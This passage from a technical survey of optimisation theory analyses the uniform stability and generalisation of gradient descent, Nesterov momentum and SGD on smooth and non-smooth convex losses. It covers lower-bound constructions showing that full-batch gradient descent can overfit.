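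They also studied Polyak's heavy-ball method, which adds a fixed multiple of the previous step to each gradient step. Its stability on quadratics is of order T/n, like that of GD. They conjectured that the bounds for both momentum methods extend to all smooth convex losses.

### When the curvature changes along the way

Attia and Koren (2021), in *Algorithmic Instabilities of Accelerated Gradient Descent*, refuted the conjecture for Nesterov's method. They showed that its stability can worsen as e^(cT)/n, where the constant c depends on ηβ, until it reaches a constant. An upper bound of the same form also holds, and the result still stands.

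To see the cause, take two runs on the same one-dimensional loss from slightly different starting points, and let Δ_t be the gap between them. It evolves as

Δ_{t+1} = (1 − ηh_t)[(1 + μ_t)Δ_t − μ_tΔ_{t−1}],

where h_t is the curvature between the two look-ahead points. On a quadratic h_t never changes, and an initial gap grows at most in proportion to T. A replaced example adds a new gap of order ηL/n at every step, which gives T²/n in total.

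If h_t can vary, the gap can grow much faster. Set μ_t = 0.9, and repeat a pattern of two steps on a straight stretch (h_t = 0) and one step at full curvature (ηh_t = 1). Starting from gaps of 1 and then 0, the sequence continues

−0.9, −1.71, 0, 1.54, 2.92, 0, …

The step at full curvature brings the two runs to the same point, but they arrive at different speeds and pass each other. They meet again three steps later, after drifting 1.71 times as far apart as in the previous cycle. Over 30 steps, the gap grows by a factor of 214. Gradient descent has no momentum, so two runs on the same loss stay together once they meet.

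Attia and Koren then built a convex function that produces such a pattern. It starts as a straight downhill slope. They simulate both runs and, about every 10/(ηβ) steps, insert a patch of curvature β exactly between the two look-ahead points. The slope is gentler at the far end of the patch, so the run behind gets the stronger push. It overtakes the other run on the next straight stretch, and by the next patch the gap is at least three times as wide. The function stays convex and β-smooth, and they stop adding patches when the gap reaches about L/(3β).

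The final step of the argument replaces the different starting points with samples that differ in one example. Nearly all examples have this function as their loss. The replaced example has zero loss in one sample, and in the other a loss that affects only the optimiser's first step. That moves the second run ahead by about ηL/n when η = 1/β, and the shared function then widens the gap between the runs.

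If L = β = η = 1, the ideal stopping time n^(1/4) is 316 steps for 10 billion examples. At that point the stability is at least 1/3 on the hard function, compared with about 0.0000025 for a linear loss. With 10,000 examples, the ideal stopping time is only 10 steps, and the first patch comes at step 33. The instability is therefore an obstacle only for large n, at least with the constants in this proof. The minimiser of the hard function also lies at a distance of order log² n from the start. Fitting it into the unit ball requires a larger β, which reduces the final gap by a factor of order log² n.

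### Making a fast optimiser stable

This result left open whether any method could combine an error of order 1/T² with a stability of order T²/n on all smooth convex losses. Attia and Koren (2022), in *Uniform Stability for First-Order Empirical Risk Minimization*, showed that one can, up to logarithmic factors. Their procedure, USOL2, converts any optimiser for smooth convex functions into a stable one, using the original optimiser as a black box.

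We can make a fast optimiser's output stable by adding a regulariser (α/2)‖w − w_0‖² and running the optimiser until it is very close to the regularised minimiser. As in regularised ERM, changing one example moves that minimiser by at most 2L/(αn). The output is therefore stable even if the optimiser's path is unstable before it gets there.

Getting close is cheap because the regularised problem is both smooth and strongly convex. Suppose the base optimiser has error at most Cβ‖w_0 − w*‖²/t^p after t steps, with p = 1 for GD and p = 2 for Nesterov's method. Run it on the regularised problem for N steps, where N^p = 4C(1 + β/α). Its error bound and the strong convexity together imply that the squared distance to the minimiser has at least halved. Restart from the new point and repeat. After 2 log₂(αn/L) rounds, for a minimiser within distance 1 of the start, the output is within L/(αn) of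 the regularised minimiser. Hence

γ ≤ 4L²/(αn), and the optimisation error is at most 3α/4.

The product of the error and n times the stability is at most 3L², which is within a constant factor of the limit L²/96. The logarithm affects only the number of steps. With Nesterov's method, T steps allow an α of order β/T², up to logarithmic factors, which gives the desired error and stability. USOL2 starts with α = β/4 and halves it after each epoch, so it does not need to know T in advance.

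At moderate sample sizes, the logarithmic factor makes the converted method slower than GD. With n = 10,000, L = β = 1 and α = 0.02, a single epoch with Nesterov's method takes about 300 steps, six times as many as GD needs for a slightly better guarantee. By the same formulas, the converted method overtakes GD only at around 200 million examples. The conversion remains the best known for the Euclidean norm, and Attia and Koren left open whether the logarithmic factor can be removed.

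The table omits constants and logarithmic factors and takes η of order 1/β.

| Method | Losses | Optimisation error | Uniform stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD | smooth convex | 1/T | T/n |
| Heavy ball, fixed momentum | convex quadratic | 1/T | T/n |
| Nesterov | convex quadratic | 1/T² | T²/n |
| Nesterov | smooth convex | 1/T² | e^(cT)/n, up to a constant |
| Nesterov converted by USOL2 | smooth convex | 1/T² | T²/n |

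### Other ways of measuring distance

Some problems have losses that are smooth or Lipschitz in a p-norm, (Σ|w_i|^p)^(1/p), rather than in the Euclidean norm (p = 2). Gradient steps adapted to other norms may push two points apart, so the usual stability proof fails. The restart argument also fails, because the error bounds of the standard methods no longer depend on the squared distance to the minimiser. In 2022 Attia and Koren gave a specific method for general norms with error near 1/T and stability of order T/n, and asked for a general conversion.

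*Black-Box Uniform Stability for Non-Euclidean Empirical Risk Minimization* (Vary, Martínez-Rubio and Rebeschini, 2024) gives a black-box method for making optimisers uniformly stable in p-norms. When p is above 2, a regulariser that is strongly convex in the p-norm and bounded on the unit ball has curvature of at most about 1/d^(1−2/p), which tends to zero as d grows. The paper therefore uses a multiple of ‖w − w_0‖_p^p, which grows as the p-th power of the distance from its minimum, at a rate that does not depend on d.

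The stability argument for strongly convex losses carries over. With regularisation weight α, the minimiser moves by order (L/(αn))^(1/(p−1)) when one example changes. Balancing this movement against an optimisation error of order α gives an excess risk of order L/n^(1/p). For p = 4 and 10,000 examples, this is 0.1L, compared with 0.01L in the Euclidean case. Vary and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better when d > n, up to a constant that depends on p. When d ≤ n, the best rate is d^(1/2−1/p)/√n, and the converted method also attains it. For p between 1 and 2, the rate is 1/√n.

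Their conversion requires more than USOL2 does. The base optimiser's iterates must stay in a bounded region, and the user must know the Lipschitz constant and a bound on the distance to the minimiser. For p < 2, the optimiser must handle smooth functions and also functions whose gradients change like a power of the distance between points.

### Momentum with random examples

In practice people mostly use momentum with SGD. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026) analyse this combination for convex, smooth, non-negative losses, without a Lipschitz assumption. They bound on-average stability, the root mean square distance between the outputs before and after a fresh draw replaces one training example, averaged over samples and the choice of example. This is weaker than uniform stability but still controls the expected generalisation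 gap.

For a constant momentum weight μ, heavy-ball and Nesterov momentum increase the stability bound for SGD by a factor of at most order (1 − μ)^(−3/2). With suitable step sizes, the excess risk is of order 1/√n after at least order n/(1 − μ) steps, regardless of the number of passes over the data.

The theorem requires a small step size, however. For heavy-ball momentum with μ = 0.9, it allows η up to about 0.0025/β, compared with 0.33/β for plain SGD. A combination of the iterates then moves exactly like plain SGD with step size η/(1 − μ) = 0.025/β, so the theorem covers momentum only at step sizes where momentum does not accelerate convergence. Under Nesterov's rising schedule, the same argument would require a step size of order 1/(βT²), so the error bound 2/(ηT²) would never become small.

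For that schedule, Lei and colleagues prove a separate bound that is polynomial in T. Two runs can differ only if they have drawn the replaced example, and then the distance between them is at most the sum of their distances from the starting point. If the training loss stays at a constant level, the mean squared distance between the runs is at most of order ηT⁴/n for T ≤ n. This bound already reaches constant order at T = n^(1/4), and for T ≥ n it no longer improves with n.

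These results are consistent with the exponential lower bound, which concerns the worst pair of samples and an algorithm that uses every example at every step. On the hard function, two runs separate by a constant after only order log n steps. SGD draws the replaced example within that many steps with probability of order (log n)/n, so even a constant separation in the runs where it does has little effect on the average. It is still unknown whether full-batch Nesterov has a large generalisation gap on typical samples.

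### Does strong convexity rescue Nesterov's method?

Accelerated gradient descent is stable over long runs when the loss is strongly convex. Consider two runs on datasets that differ in one example. After order √(β/λ) log n steps, each run is within 1/n of its minimiser, so the runs are about as close to each other as the minimisers are, and the stability is of order L²/(λn). Before that, a small gap between the runs can still grow. *Federated Accelerated Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) gives a smooth, strongly convex example on which a tiny initial difference grows by 2% every three steps.

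Li and Daescu (2026), in *A Unified Lyapunov-IQC Framework for Uniform Stability*, try to cover the whole run at once. They assume smooth, strongly convex losses with bounded gradients. They call this class "smooth quadratic", although it includes many functions that are not quadratic. They use a Lyapunov function, a single number that combines the gaps in position and momentum and should shrink at every step. Their stability bound is of order 1/√n, weaker than the 1/n that Chen and colleagues obtained for strongly convex quadratics.

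The proof has a gap because its Lyapunov function can grow when it needs to shrink. The function is ‖Δw − (1 + θ)Δv‖² + ε‖Δv‖², where Δw and Δv are the gaps between the two runs' look-ahead points and iterates, θ is the momentum weight and ε > 0 is a free constant. If Δw = (1 + θ)Δv, the first term is zero. In the direction of least curvature, the next step multiplies Δv by 2 − 2/√κ, where κ = β/λ. For κ ≥ 4 that factor is at least 1, so the function grows whatever the value of ε. With λ = 1/√n, β = 1 and n = 10,000 examples, κ is 100. The claimed bound is therefore unproved in the cases that matter most for learning.

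## What changes when the loss is not smooth?

The stability bounds for gradient descent in the last two sections rely on steps that never move two points further apart, which requires a step size of at most 2/β. The hinge loss and the absolute loss have kinks, so they have no finite β and no step size is small enough to guarantee this. In 2020 Bassily and colleagues gave the first uniform stability bounds for GD and SGD on such losses. These bounds have an extra term, of order η√T, that does not shrink as the sample grows.

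### How a kink separates two points

The loss f(w) = |w| has slope 1 to the right of zero and −1 to the left. With a step size of 0.1, a subgradient step moves the point 0.01 to −0.09 and the point −0.01 to 0.09, so the distance between them grows from 0.02 to 0.18. If the loss were β-smooth, the slopes at these two points could differ by at most 0.02β. For |w|, the slopes at two points on opposite sides of zero differ by 2 however close together the points are.

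In one dimension, such separations do not add up. The slope of a convex function never decreases from left to right, so a gradient step can increase the distance between two points only if they cross. Their new distance is then at most 2ηL, so points already further apart than that cannot separate further.

In two dimensions, the distance between two runs can grow over successive steps. Let f(w) = max{0, w₁, w₂}, again with η = 0.1, and start one run at (−0.001, −0.001) and another at (0.002, 0.001). The first run starts where the function is flat and never moves. The second run starts where the gradient is (1, 0), so it steps to (−0.098, 0.001). Now w₂ is the largest entry, so the next step goes to (−0.098, −0.099), where the function is flat. The distance between the runs grows from 0.004 to 0.097 and then to 0.138. The second step is almost perpendicular to the gap left by the first, so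 the squared distance is roughly the sum of the squared step lengths. With more coordinates, the distance could keep growing for more steps.

### The recursion and its solution

Let u and v be any two points, with subgradients g_u and g_v of the same convex function. After one step from each, the squared distance is

‖u − v‖² − 2η(g_u − g_v)·(u − v) + η²‖g_u − g_v‖².

Adding the convexity inequalities at u and v gives (g_u − g_v)·(u − v) ≥ 0, so the middle term, −2η(g_u − g_v)·(u − v), never increases the distance. If the loss is smooth and η ≤ 2/β, the middle term is also large enough to cancel the last term, η²‖g_u − g_v‖². At a kink, the middle term may be almost zero while the last term is as large as 4η²L².

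Now run GD on two samples that differ in one example, and let δ_t be the distance between the runs after t steps. At any given point, the gradients of the two empirical risks differ by at most 2L/n. This difference can push the runs apart along the existing gap, which adds at most 2η·(2L/n)·δ_t to the squared distance. The two full gradients differ by at most 2L, so the last term is still at most 4η²L². Projection onto the unit ball does not increase the distance. Hence

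δ_{t+1}² ≤ δ_t² + 4ηLδ_t/n + 4η²L².

To solve the recursion, let Δ be the largest distance that the runs reach in T steps. Summing over the steps gives

Δ² ≤ 4η²L²T + (4ηLT/n)Δ.

This is a quadratic inequality in Δ. Completing the square and using √(a² + b²) ≤ a + b yields

Δ ≤ 2ηL√T + 4ηLT/n, hence γ ≤ 2ηL²√T + 4ηL²T/n.

Since Δ covers every iterate, the bound also holds for their average. In 2026, Burla and Livni still cited it as the best known upper bound for projected GD.

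The two terms come from different parts of the recursion. The term 4ηLδ_t/n is the direct effect of the replaced example. Without 4η²L², the right side would be at most (δ_t + 2ηL/n)², so the distance would grow by at most 2ηL/n per step, exactly as for smooth losses. The term 4η²L² is the effect of kinks in the examples that the two samples share. Without 4ηLδ_t/n, the squared distance would grow by at most 4η²L² per step, so the distance would grow at most in proportion to √T over T steps.

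The η√T term does not depend on the sample size because a kink can drive the two runs apart even when the gap between them is tiny. The replaced example has weight 1/n, so it first separates the runs by at most 2ηL/n. But once they are on different sides of a kink, the shared examples can push them apart by 2ηL in a single step, however small the gap was. The ηT/n term becomes larger than the η√T term only after n²/4 steps, which is 25 million steps for 10,000 examples.

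### Drawing one example at a time

For SGD with replacement, Bassily and colleagues prove that the expected distance is at most

4ηL·min{1, T/n}·√T + 4ηLT/n.

As with smooth losses, two SGD runs stay identical until they draw the replaced example, which happens within T steps with probability at most T/n. After that, kinks in the losses on the shared examples can push the runs apart, as in GD. With 10,000 examples and 100 steps, the stability bound is 0.44ηL for SGD and about 20ηL for GD. After a full pass over the data, the two bounds are of the same order.

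A similar bound holds for SGD that goes through the examples in any fixed order, because the argument uses only the fact that the replaced example comes up once per pass.

After K passes, the generalisation gap of SGD is at most 4ηL²(√(Kn) + K) in expectation. For one pass with the standard step size 1/√n and L = 1, this bound exceeds 4 and is vacuous. An argument that does not use stability nevertheless shows that one pass has excess risk at most 1/√n. In *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025) point out that the stability bounds treat all passes alike and so cannot explain why the first one succeeds.

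*Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Lei and Ying, 2020) covers losses between smooth and kinked, whose gradients at two points u and v differ by at most a multiple of ‖u − v‖^α. Smooth losses have α = 1, losses with kinks have α = 0, and the hinge loss raised to a power q between 1 and 2 has α = q − 1. At each step, a shared example adds at most order η^(2/(1−α)) to the squared distance, compared with η² at α = 0. The number of SGD steps this analysis needs for an excess risk of order 1/√n falls from n² at α = 0 to n at α = 1/2, so a few passes are enough for the hinge loss raised to the power 1.5.

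### A problem that attains the bound

The η√T term is not an artefact of the proof. Bassily and colleagues construct two samples on which GD really does separate this fast. There are two kinds of example. An ordinary example has the loss

max{0, w₁ − ν, …, w_D − ν},

where ν is a tiny positive number and D = min{T, 1/η²}. The special example has the loss −(w₁ + … + w_D)/K with a very large K, so its slope is tiny.

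If all n examples are ordinary, GD starts on the flat part of the loss and stays at the origin. If one of them is replaced with the special example, the first step raises every coordinate by η/(nK). If ν is smaller than this, all D coordinates are now above the threshold, and the maximum has a slope of 1. The next step lowers w₁ by almost η, the one after that lowers w₂, and so on. Apart from the tiny upward drift, these steps are perpendicular to each other, so after D of them the distance from the origin is about η√D, which is the smaller of η√T and 1.

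With 10,000 examples, 10,000 steps and η = 0.01, about 10,000 coordinates end up at −0.01, so the run finishes at distance 1 from the other run, which never moved. Averaging the iterates does not help, because every coordinate that moves in the first half of the run stays low throughout the second half.

The construction lets an adversary choose the subgradient when several coordinates tie for the maximum, but this choice is not essential. If we give the coordinates slightly different thresholds, ν₁ < ν₂ < … < ν_D, the largest entry is unique at each step, so the runs only visit points where the loss has a gradient.

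The ηT/n term is also necessary, because the coin example attains it up to a constant with linear losses, which are convex and Lipschitz. The same two kinds of example show that the bound for SGD is tight, including the factor min{1, T/n}.

The construction uses up one coordinate per step, so it needs a dimension of at least min{T, 1/η²}, which is 10,000 in the example above. Livni (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, reuses coordinates with a function that also contains the differences w_j − w_i. When two neighbouring coordinates are equal, a step can raise one by η and lower the other by η. This step is perpendicular to the current parameter and adds 2η² to its squared length. The coordinates form a staircase with heights up to order ηd, and the distance from the origin grows like η√T for order d³ steps. A run of 100 million steps therefore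 needs only several hundred dimensions, up to constants.

In one dimension the η√T term disappears. By the overshooting argument above, the distance after a shared step is at most the larger of δ_t and 2ηL, so after T steps the runs are at most 2ηL + 2ηLT/n apart. Livni leaves open how much a low dimension helps in general.

The construction also depends on starting exactly at the origin. Bassily and colleagues note that a random starting point would either keep the runs away from the kinks or let them reach the kinks without harm. They left open whether a lower bound of this size holds for randomly initialised GD.

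### Many small steps

Adding the optimisation error to the stability bound gives, for L = 1,

expected excess risk ≤ 1/(2ηT) + η/2 + 2η√T + 4ηT/n.

The usual step size, η = 1/√T, makes the term 2η√T equal to 2, the full range of the loss, so the bound is vacuous for every n.

Taking more, smaller steps solves the problem. The optimisation error depends mainly on the total step length ηT, so it hardly changes if we keep ηT fixed and divide it into more steps. The kinks contribute the term 2η√T = 2ηT/√T, which then shrinks as T grows. To get all the terms down to order 1/√n, ηT must be of order √n and √T must be at least of order n. Setting T = n² and η = n^(−3/2) satisfies both conditions.

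Changing the step size during training does not reduce the number of steps the bound requires. With step sizes η_t, the sum Σ η_t replaces ηT and √(Σ η_t²) replaces η√T. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σ η_t ≤ √T · √(Σ η_t²), so T must again be of order n².

For n = 10,000, this means 100 million steps with η = 0.000001. The optimisation error is at most 0.005, the η√T term is 0.02 and the ηT/n term is 0.04, so the expected excess risk is at most 0.065. Choosing the best η for each T improves the constants:

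| Steps T | Best η | Bound on excess risk | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.20 | 10⁸ |
| 10⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.069 | 10¹⁰ |
| 10⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.035 | 10¹² |
| 10¹⁰ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.029 | 10¹⁴ |

Taking more than n² steps helps little, because the ηT/n term does not depend on how finely we divide the total step length ηT.

Each GD step uses all n examples, so n² steps need n³ gradient evaluations, or a trillion when n = 10,000. For a smooth loss with η = 1, GD reaches a guarantee of 0.02 in 50 steps, or 500,000 gradients. One pass of SGD uses 10,000 gradients and guarantees 0.01, whether or not the loss is smooth. At a million gradients per second, these three runs take about twelve days, half a second and a hundredth of a second. SGD with replacement can also take n² small steps, for a guarantee of the same order as GD's. This uses 100 million gradients,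 10,000 times as many as a single pass, and takes under two minutes.

In *Never Go Full Batch (in Stochastic Convex Optimization)*, Amir, Carmon and colleagues (2021) make the same comparison between n and n³ gradients and prove that any method that sees only full-batch gradients needs at least order n² steps in general. They also observe that the stability argument for smooth losses still works when β is as large as order √n. This suggests that when the formula of the loss is known, we can use fewer gradients by smoothing the loss first. For the hinge loss with ‖x‖ ≤ 1, replacing the corner with a piece of a parabola of width 0.01 changes the loss by at most 0.005 and makes it 100-smooth. GD with η = 0.01 then needs 5,000 steps, or 50 million gradients, for a guarantee of 0.025 on the original loss. The lower bound does not rule this out, because the smoothing changes each example's loss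 separately, and a method that sees only the average gradient cannot do that.

### Two distant outputs can both be good

In the lower-bound construction, the two runs end far apart, but both outputs have almost the lowest possible population risk. Suppose a fresh example is special with probability 1/n. About 63% of samples contain at least one special example, and GD moves a long way on these and stays at the origin on the rest. The ordinary loss is zero at both end points. The special loss differs between them by at most √D/K, which we can make as small as we like by increasing K. The generalisation gap is therefore close to zero on every sample, even though replacing one example can move the output by the radius of the domain.

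The loss at a test point hardly changes either, so this construction shows only that the argument stability is poor. To make the uniform stability equally poor, we can add a third kind of example that never occurs in the data and has loss (w₁ + … + w_D)/√D. The losses of the two outputs on this example differ by about η√D. This difference counts towards uniform stability, which is defined over every possible test point, but not towards the population risk.

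Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, stress that every minimum GD can reach in this construction generalises, and add that SGD is unstable on the same example but still learns. For GD to overfit, its steps must also lead to a point with low empirical risk and high population risk, which requires a different construction.

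## Does full-batch gradient descent really overfit?

Full-batch gradient descent (GD) does overfit on some problems. With the usual step size η = 1/√T, GD can bring the empirical risk within order 1/√n of its minimum in n steps while its excess risk does not shrink as n grows. One pass of SGD has an excess risk of order 1/√n on the same problems. Amir and colleagues proved this in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD* (February 2021) for problems whose dimension is exponential in n. By April 2024, it had been proved for dimension proportional to n.

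### How the first step marks the bad coordinates

The 2021 construction combines two problems from earlier sections. In the 2009 example with 2^n random bits, a coordinate that is zero in every training example leads to a bad minimiser. In the problem of Bassily and colleagues, GD lowers one coordinate after another until it is far from the origin. Adding the two losses together does not make GD overfit, because GD lowers the coordinates in a fixed order, and for almost every coordinate, some training example has a gradient that pushes it back up.

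GD should therefore lower only the coordinates that are zero in the whole sample. No single example shows which ones these are, but the average gradient does. Let z be a vector of d random bits, and let the loss be

f(w, z) = √(Σ_i z(i) min{w(i), 0}²) + c v_z·w + max{0, w(1), …, w(d)},

where c is tiny. The vector v_z has the entry −1/(2n) where z(i) = 0 and +1 where z(i) = 1. (The exact version adds small thresholds, so that the first and last terms are flat near the origin and the maximum has a single gradient wherever GD goes.)

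For n = 2 and the examples (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 0), the average of v_z over the sample is (−1/4, 3/8, 3/8, 1, −1/4). It is negative only in coordinates 1 and 5, which are zero in both examples. For every n, the average is negative only in coordinates that are zero throughout the sample, since a single 1 outweighs all the zeros. The first GD step moves against this average, so it raises those coordinates by a tiny amount and lowers all the others.

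From the second step on, the last term determines the updates. Only the raised coordinates are above zero, so GD lowers one of them by η at each step. This does not increase the training loss, because every training example has z(i) = 0 in these coordinates. But a fresh example has ones in about half of them, so its loss after T steps is about η√(T/2), whereas the population risk at the origin is zero. For the average of the iterates, the loss is about 0.41η√T, because the coordinates that GD lowers late in the run count for less. With η = 1/√T, this is a constant.

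The square root in the loss matters when η is small. When T coordinates equal −η, their squares sum to η²T, as in the 2009 example, and taking the square root gives η√T.

Amir and colleagues combine this problem with one on which GD is simply too slow to reach the minimum. For every η, T and n, some problem then has

expected excess risk of order at least min{η√T + 1/(ηT), 1}.

For a given T, the best step size is T^(−3/4), which makes both terms equal to T^(−1/4). This is 0.1 after 10,000 steps, 0.03 after a million and 0.01 after 100 million. Reaching an excess risk of ε therefore takes at least order 1/ε⁴ steps, compared with 1/ε² for SGD. The stability bound for non-smooth losses guarantees the same accuracy after order 1/ε⁴ steps, given 1/ε² examples, so this step count is tight.

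### Why a regulariser does not shorten the run

The minimiser of the regularised empirical risk generalises on every problem when λ is of order 1/√n, so GD might generalise too if it minimised this objective. Amir and colleagues tested this with the step sizes 2/(λ(t + 1)), a standard choice for strongly convex functions.

After T steps, the regularised objective is within order 1/(λT) of its minimum. By strong convexity, the output is then within order 1/(λ√T) of the minimiser, and this distance is the trouble. It adds a term 1/(λ√T) to the usual bound for regularised ERM:

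expected excess risk of order at most 1/(λ√T) + 1/(λn) + λ.

On a variant of the hard problem above, the excess risk is at least of order 1/(λ√T) + λ. This is because, without projection, the iterate equals −2/(λT(T + 1)) times the sum of t·g_t over all steps, where g_t is the gradient at step t. If the gradients are perpendicular unit vectors, this sum has length about √(T³/3), so the iterate moves about 1.15/(λ√T) from the origin, entirely in bad directions.

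With n = T = 10,000 and λ = 0.01, the term 1/(λ√T) equals 1. The regularised objective is then within order 0.01 of its minimum, but the excess risk can still be of order 1. The best λ for T steps is T^(−1/4), which gives an excess risk of order T^(−1/4), the same as plain GD with its best step size. Regularised GD reaches the optimal rate if it runs for n² steps, but so does plain GD.

The lower bound for full-batch methods in *Never Go Full Batch* also covers momentum, line search, adaptive step sizes, proximal methods and data-independent noise, so these changes to GD do not help either. The bound holds even if each query returns the exact shape of the empirical risk in a small neighbourhood, including its second derivatives. This general result still requires a dimension exponential in n.

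### From exponential to quadratic dimension

The lower bounds are only a weak warning about overfitting, because their constructions need exponential dimension. With a billion parameters and T = n, the construction for plain GD covers training sets of at most 20 examples. This left open the possibility that GD needs only about log d examples in general, in which case the lower bounds would hardly matter.

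*The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (Schliserman, Sherman and Koren, 2024; ALT 2025) ruled this out. It reduced the dimension to order nT + n², which is n² when T = n, and so showed that GD with the usual step size can need at least order √d examples.

They replaced the 2009 example with Feldman's landscapes, where 2^n marked points fit into order n dimensions and a marked point with no hill in the sample is a bad minimiser. Leading GD to such a point is hard for two reasons. The landscape is flat out to a constant distance from the origin. The marked points are also only nearly perpendicular, so a step towards one moves GD a little towards or away from the others, and these side effects add up over many steps.

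Schliserman and colleagues avoid both by using T copies of the landscape in T perpendicular subspaces of dimension 178n. The hills start at a distance of order η from the origin, so a single step in each copy is enough, and no two steps in the same copy can interfere. The aim is to move GD a little towards the bad point u₀ in every copy, which puts it at a distance of order η√T from the origin overall.

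A steering term in the loss makes GD visit the copies in turn. Write w_k for the part of the parameter in copy k. The steering term is

max over marked points u and copies k of { (3/8) u·w_k − (1/2) u·w_{k+1} },

with a tiny positive floor. Suppose that the first copy already contains a tiny multiple of u₀ and the others are at zero. The maximum is then at k = 1 and u = u₀, and the gradient step adds (η/2)u₀ to the second copy. Now the second copy has the largest value, so the next step removes (3η/8)u₀ from it and adds (η/2)u₀ to the third. A pulse of size η/2 passes down the line and leaves η/8 behind in each copy.

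The training loss does not change as this happens. Any other marked point has an inner product of at most 1/8 with u₀, so a copy containing (η/2)u₀ reaches a height of at most η/16 on the training landscapes, which is below their floor of 3η/32. A fresh example's landscape has a hill at u₀ with probability 1/2, and there each copy reaches η/8, which is η/32 above the floor. Combining T copies as the square root of a sum of squares gives an excess of η√T/32 on half of all examples, or about η√T/64 on average.

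The point u₀ depends on the whole sample, so to find it GD must store the sample in the parameter. Schliserman and colleagues add 2n² coordinates for this memory, arranged as n² planes, and give each example a random plane. A linear term in the loss moves the parameter in that plane, in a direction that encodes the example's landscape. With probability above 1/2, no two of the n examples share a plane, and the whole sample can then be recovered from the iterate after one step. Another term takes a maximum over all possible memories. The true memory attains this maximum, so the gradient step also moves the parameter slightly towards the matching u₀ in the first copy. Burla and Livni's link function, introduced two years later, works on the same principle.

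The gradient is unique at every point that GD can visit, so Schliserman and colleagues can round off the kinks in a tiny neighbourhood without changing the path. Their loss is therefore differentiable everywhere, and the overfitting does not depend on the choice of subgradients. This is consistent with the stability of GD on smooth losses, because the rounded loss must have a smoothness constant above 2/η. Otherwise the bounds for smooth losses would apply and the excess risk would be small.

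However, storing the sample this way requires exact arithmetic. With 30 examples there are about a billion marked points, so describing one landscape takes about a billion bits, all of which must be encoded in a single direction in a plane. GD on a real computer, which rounds every number, could not do this.

### An oracle that knows the sample

Livni reduced the dimension to order n in April 2024. His proof starts with an invalid version of GD and then shows how to make it valid.

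At a kink, a rule called a first-order oracle determines which subgradient GD receives. For example, the function max{0, −w(1), …, −w(d)} has every negative coordinate vector −e_i as a subgradient at the origin. If the oracle returns −e_5, GD increases the fifth coordinate. If the oracle's choice could depend on the sample, the steering problem would be easy, because the oracle could find the bad minimiser and always return a subgradient that moves GD towards it.

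Feldman's points suit this plan if we choose them to be vectors of zeros and ones. Livni uses e^(d/258) vectors, each with at least 7d/16 ones, and any two have at most 5d/16 ones in common. Let v* be a vector with no hill in the sample. The oracle makes GD raise only coordinates where v* has a one. These steps are along coordinate axes, so they are perpendicular to each other even though they all lead towards v*. One copy of the landscape is therefore enough, whereas Schliserman and colleagues needed T copies.

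The staircase function from the previous section also lets coordinates be reused, which allows order d³ steps in d dimensions. When T is much smaller than d³, Livni moves whole blocks of coordinates at a time. At the end of the run, the inner product of the parameter with any other marked point is at most about 45/49 of its inner product with v*. Another point could share the highest steps of the staircase, but not enough of them to match the inner product with v*. Livni sets the floor of the landscape between the two values, so the training loss stays flat while fresh examples with a hill at v* have a higher loss.

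A real oracle has to choose a subgradient for each example z from the current point w and z alone. This restriction is essential because, as Amir and colleagues point out, an oracle with access to the whole sample in advance could make even one-pass SGD fail. Livni's oracle is weaker than that, since it may use only the examples that the algorithm has already processed. In one-pass SGD the next example is still unseen, whereas in GD the oracle can use the entire sample from the second step onwards.

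The reduction to an ordinary oracle adds one coordinate x to the parameter. Give every possible example z a number α(z) between 0 and 1, and add to its loss the term

(γ/2)(x² − 2α(z)x),

where γ is tiny. GD then moves x towards the average ᾱ of these numbers over the sample, and after t steps x = ᾱ(1 − (1 − γη)^t). For a suitable choice of the numbers, every combination of sample and step produces a different x. An oracle that sees the current point can therefore work out from x which sample GD is using and how far the run has got. Choosing subgradients by such a rule is legal, but no one would write a program that did so.

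Livni removes the strange rule by building it into the loss. The number of possible examples is finite, so there are finitely many samples and finitely many points that GD could visit. For each example z, list every such point w_j together with the loss f_j there and the subgradient g_j that the rule would return. Then define a new loss as the largest of the tangent planes:

f̂(w, z) = max_j { f_j + g_j·(w − w_j) }.

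Here w includes the extra coordinate. A maximum of linear functions is convex, and its slope is no larger than that of the steepest plane. At each visited point, that point's own plane attains the maximum. Because of the x² term, a plane from another point with a different gradient lies below it by at least (γ/2) times the squared difference between the two values of x. The only gradient at the visited point is therefore the one the rule would have chosen, so GD on the new loss follows the illegal path with any oracle. The difference between the old and new losses at the output can be as small as we like.

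This replaces a memory of 2n² coordinates with a single number, although that number needs even more precision.

### As bad as the worst minimiser

With these pieces, Livni proves that for T up to order d³ some problem has, with probability at least 1/2,

excess risk of order at least min{d/n, 1} · min{η√T, 1}.

The factor d/n appears because hills have to be rarer when there are more examples than dimensions, as in Feldman's own lower bound.

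If d is at least of order n + T^(1/3), the first factor is a constant. Adding the problem on which GD is too slow gives the bound η√T + 1/(ηT) of Amir and colleagues, now in dimension linear in n for runs of up to n² steps, since T^(1/3) is then at most n^(2/3). This is also the smallest dimension that could work for the usual settings, because GD with η = 1/√T and T of order n nearly minimises the empirical risk. Carmon and colleagues showed that every such near-minimiser has excess risk at most of order d/n + 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

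Livni's bound reaches the same value. For η = 1/√T and T between n and n^1.5, the worst-case excess risk of GD is

d/n + 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

GD then needs about d/ε + 1/ε² examples to reach accuracy ε, the same as an arbitrary ERM. With n = 10,000, its excess risk is of order 0.01 in 100 dimensions, 0.1 in 1,000 dimensions and a constant in 10,000 dimensions, while the excess risk of one-pass SGD is of order 0.01 in all three cases. With these settings, GD therefore has no implicit bias towards good minimisers that would help on every convex problem.

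The constants in the proof are small. Even with d much larger than n, its lower bound on the excess risk is at most about 0.000007, which exceeds 1/√n only when n is around 20 billion or more. The theorem shows how the error scales, but not that GD would do visibly worse than SGD on 10,000 examples.

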